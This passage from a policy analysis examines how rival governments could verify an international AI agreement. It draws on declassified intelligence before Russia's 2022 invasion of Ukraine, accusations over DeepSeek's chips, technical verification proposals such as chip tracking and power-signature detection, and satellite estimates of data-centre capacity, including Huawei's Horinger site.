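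A run only slightly above the threshold would lead to a dispute like the one over Lop Nor. A joint body that could estimate computation only roughly would have to report that it couldn't tell whether the run had crossed the threshold, and B would quote the report as proof of innocence. The body could reduce this problem by stating in advance how large a run must be before its methods can identify it.

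The agreement could also require developers to keep tamper-resistant records of what their chips have done. Inspectors would then still have evidence to examine years after a suspected run, so A could wait until its source was safe before asking for an inspection.

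## Case history: declassified intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Governments with secret evidence of nuclear and missile violations have often released it late or kept it to themselves. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain instead told allies, Ukraine, the Kremlin and finally the press what their agencies thought was coming. This was an unusually large case of strategic declassification, the deliberate release of secret intelligence to influence other governments or the public. The accusation concerned a future attack rather than a broken treaty, but Washington couldn't show others how it knew, and A would have the same problem with an informant's report of a hidden training run.

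### From private briefings to public claims

In mid-October 2021, President Biden's advisers briefed him on intercepted messages, reports from human sources and satellite images that pointed to a Russian attack on several fronts. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes what followed. At a summit in Rome at the end of the month, Biden told the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy part of what he had learned, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In early November, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow and warned Vladimir Putin by telephone of the consequences he would face if he invaded. Later that month, Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's 30 ambassadors in Brussels.

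The first planned public release came on 3 December. According to *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024), White House staff found commercial satellite photographs of the same troops that American spy satellites had seen. They added details from secret briefings and gave the package to a reporter at The Washington Post.

From mid-January the claims became more frequent and more specific. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, note that the early releases relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive images, while the later ones, about Russian plots, probably drew on more sensitive intelligence. The later claims were therefore harder for outsiders to check.

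| Date | Public claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **3 December** | Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | Russia attacked on three fronts in February |
| **14 January** | Russia had sent operatives to fake an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine | After an explosion in Donetsk on 18 February, separatist leaders asked Moscow to intervene |
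| **22 January** | Russia wanted to install Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian MP, as leader | Nobody could check, because Russia failed to take Kyiv |
| **3 February** | Russia was planning a fake video of a massacre, with actors as mourners | Officials published no evidence of the plan |
| **11 February** | The invasion could begin "any day now" | It began 13 days later |

The timing is harder to judge than the table suggests. On 10 February, American agencies told the White House to expect the attack around the 16th or 17th. White House spokesman John Kirby told Calabresi that the disclosures "bought at least a week". They may have, but the forecast could simply have been off by a week. Dylan and Maguire mention another possible reason for the timing. According to a Western intelligence report, China had asked Russia to wait until the Beijing Olympics were over.

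A warning that prevents the action it predicted can also remove the evidence that it was right. Britain sent troops to Kuwait in 1961 because its intelligence services expected an Iraqi attack, but the attack never came. If Russia dropped its plan for the video because Washington had exposed it, the result would look the same as if the plan had never existed.

The agencies' clearest mistake was about the course of the war after the invasion. American reports predicted that Kyiv would fall in perhaps a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022). Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, traces the error partly to American and British reliance on Russia's own inflated estimates of its forces. An agency can thus learn a rival's plans and still misjudge its ability to carry them out. A stolen report on a secret AI project could mislead in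 the same way, because the project's managers would have reasons to exaggerate their progress.

### How agencies cleared the releases

White House staff proposed what to share, and the agencies that had collected the intelligence decided what wording was safe. Even the message Burns took to Moscow went through this process. Haines told the Taipei Times that officials from different agencies could "weigh in on anything before it went out the door".

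According to Calabresi, the rules that developed required a proposed release to serve a stated aim, such as strengthening NATO, and to rest on judgments in which analysts had high confidence. Staff learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics instead of whole reports. The office handling the requests had fewer than ten people. It went from receiving one or two requests a month to sometimes receiving many more than that in a day. Clearance usually took weeks, but on 22 February officials took 15 minutes to approve a warning for Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, who was in the State Department building.

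Careful editing reduces the risk to sources but can't remove it. Jones points out that the target learns from each release whom the United States is watching. Dylan and Maguire note that in 1927 British prime minister Stanley Baldwin quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. Moscow changed its codes, and for two decades Britain could read far less high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic. An opponent that learns which channel is compromised can also feed false information into it. For this reason, Burton Gerber, a former CIA station chief in Moscow, thought before the invasion that Washington had said too much.

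Editing also removes much of what would persuade a sceptic. When State Department spokesman Ned Price announced the plan for the fake video, Associated Press reporter Matthew Lee asked to see the declassified information. Price said he had just delivered it, and Lee answered that he had heard only a series of allegations.

### What the disclosures achieved

The campaign failed as deterrence. Burns returned from Moscow believing that Putin had already made up his mind. The political scientists Riemer and Sobelman (2023) studied Israel's disclosures about Hezbollah's missile production and Turkey's about the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. They argue that disclosure can force an opponent to adjust its plans, but may fail if the opponent is determined or can withstand public pressure. Putin fits both descriptions. Publicity may even have made it harder for him to retreat. Dylan and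 Maguire wonder whether he could still have backed down without losing face.

A less committed government may react differently. In September 2023, the White House revealed details of a Serbian build-up on the border with Kosovo, and Serbia began withdrawing within days. European governments had also applied pressure and Britain had announced more troops for Kosovo, so the withdrawal can't be attributed to the disclosure alone. Calabresi reports that American officials also believe disclosures helped stop Russian arms deals with China and Iran. However, months of similar releases didn't stop North Korea from arming Russia.

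The campaign did more to unite allies, although it changed fewer minds than Washington had hoped. According to Jones, after about a month of briefings the sceptical governments agreed to start planning for an invasion, while keeping their own view of how likely it was. By mid-February, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was publicly warning Russia of serious consequences, but he wouldn't threaten to cancel the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline until Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine. It is impossible to say how much of the eventual unity came from the intelligence, because the invasion itself would have pushed the allies together.

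Pre-empting Russia's excuses probably worked best. According to Calabresi, after weeks of warnings about staged attacks, the explosion in Donetsk gave Moscow no diplomatic cover. Survey experiments suggest that such excuses can matter. *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports two, one run on the day of the invasion and the other in February 2024, which randomly varied whether people saw Russian false claims and corrections by American political figures. Some false claims, especially highly emotional ones, could lower support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine. A convincing film of a massacre might have done the same. However, the experiments tested corrections, whereas Washington issued its warnings before the false claims appeared.

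The warnings to Ukraine had mixed results. President Zelensky feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that this was what Putin wanted. In November, he secretly sent an official to tell a European government that the war scare was fake. The public warnings irritated him. Ukrainian military intelligence took them more seriously. From January it rented safe houses around Kyiv under cover of a training exercise, and on 18 February its chief received a three-hour briefing on Russia's plan to seize Hostomel airfield outside the city. The commander of the army, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, still thinks Ukraine suffered badly because it declared martial law too late. Others told the Taipei Times that a public alarm would have sent millions fleeing and that the country might have fallen.

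### Why allies did not believe it

The memory of Iraq was one reason the American warnings met with doubt. In 2003, Washington and London had justified an invasion with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. One European foreign minister reminded Secretary of State Antony Blinken of having believed the Americans then, and complained that the new warnings came with the words "You have to take our word for it". Officials' confidence did not help listeners tell a sound case from a bad one. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, notes that Washington presented its intelligence as beyond dispute both in 2003 and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it was right.

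But missing evidence was only part of the problem. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the United States held back nothing that would have changed the allies' minds. Etienne de Poncins, the French ambassador in Kyiv, largely agrees. He told Taipei Times that the French had "all the same information about the troops at the border" but disagreed with the Americans about what Putin was thinking.

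The sceptics had reasonable arguments. Russia reportedly expected only 10 percent of Ukrainians to resist, but that was still about four million people, far too many for the force at the border. Polish intelligence saw that the troops in Belarus, who would have to take Kyiv, were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition. Many services concluded that Putin was bluffing, since a full invasion would fail. They were largely right about the plan's weaknesses but wrongly inferred that Putin would see them too.

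French officials also discounted the briefings because they knew, as Dylan and Maguire point out, that Washington and London wanted to change French policy. Germany's intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, was so unconvinced that he flew to Kyiv for meetings on the eve of the invasion, and Polish intelligence had to help him get out.

The listeners could learn little from Moscow's denials because most Russian officials didn't know about the invasion plan. Putin had hidden it even from his foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and his chief negotiator on Ukraine, Dmitry Kozak. Kozak spoke often with Zelensky's chief of staff, who considered a full invasion unthinkable. If Kozak offered reassurance, he was probably sincere.

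### What a release makes public

The Post's story and Price's announcement made Washington's claim to have evidence a public signal, but the intercepts behind that claim remained private.

A made-up example shows how much more raw evidence can persuade an ally than a claim alone. Suppose the ally thinks there is a 3% chance of an invasion. If it sees raw evidence that is nine times as likely to appear before an invasion as during a bluff, its estimate rises to about 22%. Now suppose it hears only Washington's claim that an invasion is coming. With Iraq in mind, it thinks Washington would make that claim 90% of the time if an invasion were coming and 30% of the time if not. The claim is therefore only three times as likely if an invasion is coming, and the ally's estimate rises to about 8%.

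Even showing the raw evidence would not have produced agreement. A government that started at 30% would reach 79% on the same evidence that took the sceptic to 22%. Each would know what the other had seen, and they would still disagree about whether to act, much as the French and Americans did over the satellite photographs. Commercial images made the build-up public, but governments still had to judge Russia's intentions.

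An accusation from a distrusted source can even make people less likely to believe it. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, some read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court, and a control group read neither. The American accusation lowered belief in Russia's guilt, support for sanctions, and trust in the United States as a source. The court's accusation had small effects, mostly in the intended direction, and raised trust in the court. The study didn't involve declassified intelligence, but a government that releases intelligence publicly has to overcome the same distrust.

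Even anonymous disclosures may persuade a domestic audience. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. A leak about a Chinese laboratory could therefore win support in the United States without having any effect in Indonesia.

NATO's members partly avoided the problem of disbelief by planning for an invasion, which all of them would be able to see. They didn't need to agree on the intelligence in December, because they could wait to impose sanctions until Russian forces attacked. The private evidence still gave them time to prepare.

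### Accusations about Chinese developers' chips

Biden's officials called their method "intelligence diplomacy," which they defined to include using intelligence to verify treaties. American officials have since made similar but looser claims about AI.

In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The Reuters story also alleged that the company might have used shell companies to get around American restrictions on advanced chips, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. It said DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia's H100 chips after Washington banned their sale to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully bought a different model, the H800.

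A more specific accusation followed on 23 February 2026, when Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* quoted a senior Trump administration official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of them before releasing the model. According to the version in Deccan Herald, the official declined to say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and the expansive use of export controls, an objection that would apply whether or not the chips were there.

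The charge may well be true, but outsiders could do little to test it. A satellite image of the data centre wouldn't show which chips were inside. Given the prediction that traces would be hidden, a model without any would be consistent with both guilt and innocence. And because the official was anonymous, unlike Price, who spoke on the record in early 2022, other governments couldn't be sure they were hearing the settled view of the US government.

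American policy gave listeners another reason for caution. In late 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell an older chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The Blackwell ban stayed in place. *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips* reports that some Republican lawmakers objected to the H200 decision. Evidence of smuggling is useful in that domestic argument, so an official might publicise it without trying to persuade Beijing or third countries.

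Documents give critics more to examine. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* reports that the American lawmaker John Moolenaar used records of Nvidia's work in 2024 to argue that the company had helped DeepSeek improve models that China's military later used. Readers could judge from the records what Nvidia had done, but the records were weaker evidence about the Chinese military, and Moolenaar accepted that its use of DeepSeek's technology had not been publicly known at the time. Officials have also accused Chinese developers of copying American models, which raises different questions of proof.

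### A troop build-up and a training run

The Ukraine campaign had several advantages that an accusation about AI would lack.

| | Russian build-up, 2021–22 | Undeclared training run |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible from outside** | Tanks, field hospitals and blood supplies near a border | A building and its power and cooling equipment |
| **Time available** | About five months from the start of the build-up to the attack | Weeks or months, possibly over before anyone notices |
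| **Innocent explanation** | A military exercise or a bluff | Weather forecasting, cloud services or a smaller AI project |
| **What would settle the dispute** | The invasion | Access to the chips or reliable records of their use |

The last row matters most because the invasion on 24 February 2022 showed everyone who had been right. Taipei Times reports that many European services came away with new respect for the CIA and wanted to work more closely with it. An agency that correctly reported a hidden training run might never be publicly proved right. The developer could release the finished model and deny the size of the run, or use the model secretly and release nothing. Other governments would have no outcome to check the agency's reports against, so a good service would struggle to earn their trust, and they might go on trusting a careless one.

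Speed is less of an obstacle, since officials cleared one urgent warning in 15 minutes. But an accusation helps only if somebody acts on it. The February 2026 charge against DeepSeek came too late to affect the model's training, because the model was reportedly days from release.

A and B could borrow the compromise that NATO's members reached in 2021, when they agreed on what to do before they agreed on the facts. Their agreement could require an inspection within days of any accusation that names a site and a period, even if the accuser reveals nothing about its source. Penalties would wait for the inspectors' findings, which both governments would see. A would then not have to persuade anyone that its informant was reliable, although naming the site could still help B find the informant.

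## Technical assessments: what each means of checking AI would show, and to whom

An inspection clause would help A only if its agencies noticed a site worth inspecting and the inspectors could work out what the chips there had been used for. Researchers have examined both problems in technical reports since 2024, usually sorting methods of checking by technology or by how much access each one needs. For two rival governments, it also matters whether the results would be available to A alone, to both governments, or to the public.

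### Two places to hide a training run

B could hide a training run at a site A doesn't know about, or at a declared site where the chips are supposedly doing something else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) used this distinction in an early classification and listed ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) added the problem of proving that the model being tested is the one its owner uses.

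Two longer reports followed in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares types of agreement, from sharing knowledge about risks to regulating what data centres compute. The newest report, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came out on 24 November. In it, Chinese and Western authors discuss how to turn broad policy goals into checkable claims.

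| | What it aims to check | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wasil and colleagues** | Unauthorised training runs and data centres | Five that a state can use alone, three kinds of inspection, two chip functions | States already use the unilateral methods in other fields; chip functions may need more research |
| **Scher and Thiergart** | Where chips are, whether they run large training jobs, whether tested models are genuine | Inspections, re-running declared work, limits on data links, chip functions | Inspections could start at once; most other methods need years |
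| **Baker and colleagues** | Undeclared or falsely declared use of thousands of chips for months | Chip security features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Methods that rely on people need little preparation; the technical ones are open to evasion until research advances |
| **Harack and colleagues** | Compliance with five families of agreements | A state's own monitoring, special hardware in data centres, a data centre that both sides have vetted | Rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort |
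| **Shih and colleagues** | Compliance with shared safety commitments | Oversight, technical proof, built-in infrastructure | Maturity varies; practical arrangements need more research and testing |

The reports agree that governments could use people and inspections soon, but that the equipment that would show what a chip has computed isn't ready for use against a determined state. The estimates in years are expert judgments and count from the start of a serious effort, so they don't shrink just because time passes.

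### What A could learn alone

Wasil and colleagues think a state could use five methods without permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. They call all of these national technical means, although in arms treaties the term doesn't cover informants. Baker and colleagues add hacking and intercepted messages.

Customs and financial records show what a country has bought. If B imported far more advanced chips than its declared data centres could hold, A would suspect that the rest were elsewhere. Smuggling makes this comparison much less exact. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would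 be about a third of China's total. An intelligence agency could probably narrow the range.

Energy use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site can do, though Wasil and colleagues think such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A would also need B's electricity records, which B's utilities wouldn't hand over, so in practice A would have to steal them.

Harack and colleagues conclude that a state working alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the rival computes. Baker and colleagues consider the chief merit of national intelligence to be that it doesn't need the other side's consent. The drawbacks they identify are that it is adversarial, that third parties can't easily check it, and that nobody knows how well it would work.

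These sources also differ in how well B can guess what A has seen. Unlike an intercepted message, a gap in the customs records is close to a shared signal, because B knows its own imports and can assume that A follows the chip trade.

Whistleblowers are harder to classify, because the audience depends on whom they tell. If an engineer at one of B's laboratories goes to A's embassy, only A learns of the run. A report to a joint body could reach both governments, and a report to a newspaper reaches everyone. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying for such reports, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also estimates that the researchers who matter most number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for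 an agency to watch. But companies are handing more of the research to AI systems, and a secret project that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants.

### How large a secret project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the size below which each method of finding a hidden site stops working. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

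Whether a site of a given size matters depends on the compute threshold. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments with a rough calculation of how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits. The draft agreement on superintelligence would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes training uses 40% of that.

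| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Detectable if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | 1 month | 79 years | With difficulty |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | 10 months | About 800 years | No distinctive outward sign |

B could exceed the lower limit within a month at a site that A would probably never notice, but the same site would need decades to exceed the higher one. Raising the limit would therefore help A more than a large improvement in its intelligence gathering. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs, so a limit that is easy to check may soon allow dangerous models.

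Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They cite public data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to identify the owners of most of the rest. That would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for, which they use as a rough ceiling on the number hidden. Chips are much harder to locate than to link to an owner, since the same kind of public research had located facilities holding only 15% of them. They warn that their 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis of open sources, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

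The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a lower figure. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. A reader's comment on a follow-up post about further research quotes the group's estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The group puts 80% confidence in that range, but says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a matching figure of 98.5% for the share of existing chips the two governments could track down.

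The gap between 1.5% and 5% is smaller than it looks, because the estimates assume different evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure is based on public records, while the AI Futures Project assumes a competent American government that can use chip companies' customer files. The AI Futures Project's figure also depends on the word "unambiguous". The government might well have some evidence of a larger diversion but not enough to prove it, and would then have to choose whether to make an accusation, ask questions or wait.

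These estimates don't cover how many months a secret project would stay hidden. *Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the other side would have that long to find it. This relies on an estimate that cutting research computing tenfold makes the most rapid phase of AI progress about six times slower, with a range from 3.5 to 8.

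If that is right, A could tolerate some uncertainty and would have years to collect evidence. But the result depends on keeping better algorithms away from the hidden project, since ideas spread more easily than chips. The scenario therefore lets legal projects grow mainly by adding hardware and restricts research on algorithms. One reader objected that a secret team could rediscover the forbidden ideas.

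Scher's figures support this objection. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden team would still need more hardware to learn which ones were useful.

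Another way to hide a training run is to spread it across many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), judges it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret while the draft agreement, which MIRI also produced, is in force. Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that scattered training will work almost as well as training in one place, and infer that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. The pessimistic assumption is safer for A and B, who have no inspectors.

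### What both governments could see

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This could begin immediately if both governments allowed it, but they might not, since inspectors could also spy. *Introducing Plan A* describes the aim as "common knowledge" of where all existing chips are. If both governments received the count together, it would also be common knowledge in the game-theoretic sense.

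Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for, so Scher and Thiergart would have each data centre keep a register of its work. Inspectors would re-run samples of that work in a data centre both sides trusted, then check whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run. If the threshold for a forbidden run is low, the accounts of chip time must be very accurate. On the assumptions used in the table, 10,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in a six-month round, and a run of 10²⁴ would use only 1.6% of them. With a threshold of 10²⁷, the site couldn't complete a forbidden run in the round even if it did nothing else.

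Chips could also report on themselves. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers in known places. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. If A's companies had designed the chips, B would also worry that the reporting function might do more than A admitted. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. A chip's report becomes a shared signal only when both governments trust the chip, which is presumably why Shih and colleagues discuss research on verification that both countries could trust from the beginning.

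Simpler equipment avoids some of these problems. Inspectors could make sure the cables between groups of chips were too slow for large training runs. They could also attach a power meter outside the operator's control. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that answering users' questions does not produce.

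Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data centres. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of the eight disguises they then tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

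In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work by its power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. The simulations give some reason to be more optimistic, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real data centre with many chips. The meter detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

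False alarms would be frequent across a whole country. If B had 100 metered sites and each meter took one reading a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false alarm every ten days. If both governments received the readings, B could explain each alarm before A drew conclusions.

Cost seems to be a minor obstacle. In a summary of the Plan A scenario, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* gives a timeline of one to two years for the technology. That is more optimistic than the reports of July 2025, which describe several of the technical problems as unsolved.

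### What everyone could read

Anyone, including both governments, can read published evidence, but they may be unable to check it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let in independent assessors, who study the companies from the inside and publish their findings. China's government can read those findings but can't confirm them, because it didn't choose the assessors, can't question the staff they spoke to, and can't see what a published report leaves out.

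Beijing would probably give little weight to a favourable report, because a company that was breaking an agreement would want one too. An unfavourable report would carry more weight, because the company would have wanted to prevent it. Published assessments could therefore credibly warn other countries about American laboratories, but would be much less useful for reassuring those countries.

B would have more reason to trust the same work if it had a say in who did it. Scher proposes that the agreement's own inspectorate place permanent auditors inside AI companies, and cites the inspectors who have worked full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors answer to a domestic regulator, so they are a precedent for full-time inspection on site but not for admitting a rival's representatives. Scher also suggests regular statements, signed by five or more employees from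 different divisions, that no forbidden research is going on. A government could order people to sign a false statement, but each extra signatory would be one more person who knows it is false.

### Following one suspicion

Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B has hidden a training run this round. A's analysts then find that B has imported 12,000 more chips than its declarations account for. If such a gap is ten times as likely when B is hiding a run as when it isn't, A's estimate rises to about 34%. At this stage, only A knows of the suspicion.

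Because the evidence comes from trade records, A can ask about the missing chips without endangering an informant, but it needs a channel for asking. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed channel between the two countries for AI incidents. The channel is meant for warnings, but governments could also use one like it for accusations.

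B answers that the chips are at a declared cloud-computing centre. If the agreement had joint inspectors, they could go there and count them. If the chips were missing, both governments would know that B's answer was false. If the chips were there, the remaining question would be how they were being used, and the inspectors could check the power meter.

Suppose the meter performs as well as it did in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, even against the best disguise. An alarm would raise A's estimate from 34% to more than 99%. A clean record would lower it to about 6%, close to where it stood before rising to 34%, and B would know that A had seen the record. But the record would cover only the metered site, so A would still have to rely on its own agencies for the rest of the country.

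Either government could then publish the inspectors' findings without exposing a source, because nothing in them would have come from secret intelligence. A's agencies would have decided only where to look.

This sequence works only if the shared equipment is already in place. A meter can't show what the chips did before it was installed, and two governments in a dispute are unlikely to agree on whose meter to use. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now, before there is an agreement to verify.

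## Measurements from commercial satellites and open sources

Two governments that can't agree on whose measuring equipment to use can still buy satellite images of each other's data centres. Researchers outside government already combine such images with building permits and company statements to estimate how much computing a site can do. They publish many of these estimates, so both governments can see the same figures.

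### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives a rough measure of the computing inside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research institute's analysts recognise AI data centres from above by looking for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. Warehouses and factories lack this combination. Free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which one pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

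They then convert the cooling equipment into IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

A unit's capacity depends on its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Finally, the analysts convert power into chips:

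number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network.

Analysts seldom know which chips a building holds, so they usually infer the chip model from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened.

Analysts can check their estimates against permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, corresponds to about 212 MW. Estimates usually agree less closely than this. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

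The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Analysts could also underestimate Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia

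Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers, which tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, need a lot of cooling. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

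Three of the four appeared to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured ghost images around them, which appear when the blades move while the satellite records one colour after another. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also mentions cars parked outside one building. The record lowers the power estimate because only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are in use.

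| Step | Estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Buildings with AI chips** | 4 | Sparse cooling suggests ordinary servers, but nobody has looked inside |
| **IT power that the cooling supports** | 286 MW | 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, here about 204–400 MW |
| **After allowing for empty racks** | 216 MW | The occupancy rate is for the whole district |
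| **In the three running buildings** | 170 MW | Moving fans don't show how full a building is |
| **Chips** | About 113,000 | Analysts inferred the models from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay |
| **H100-equivalents** | 81,000 | 90% range of 36,000–141,000 |

The top of the final range is almost four times the bottom, but the central estimate seems at least plausible given Huawei's sales figures. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and at the central estimate Horinger would account for roughly 11% of them.

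An error of this size matters little for some questions. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, so no plausible correction would change which is larger. The error matters much more if an agreement sets a power limit for each site. With a 100 MW limit, and errors equally likely in both directions, the estimate would have to reach about 140 MW before A could be 90% sure that B had exceeded the limit.

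### American and Chinese coverage

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* launched the project in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. On 3 December it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. That is about three times the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten found public researchers had located, probably because tracking has expanded so quickly.

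Most of the sites are in the United States. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese, because sites in China are hard to verify from open sources. China also has fewer advanced chips, but that explains only part of the difference. Horinger and another large site in Inner Mongolia together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so these two sites would hold about a tenth of that stock, which has grown since.

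Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, for the research company SemiAnalysis, covers more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds. The total is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts for the United States at the end of 2026.

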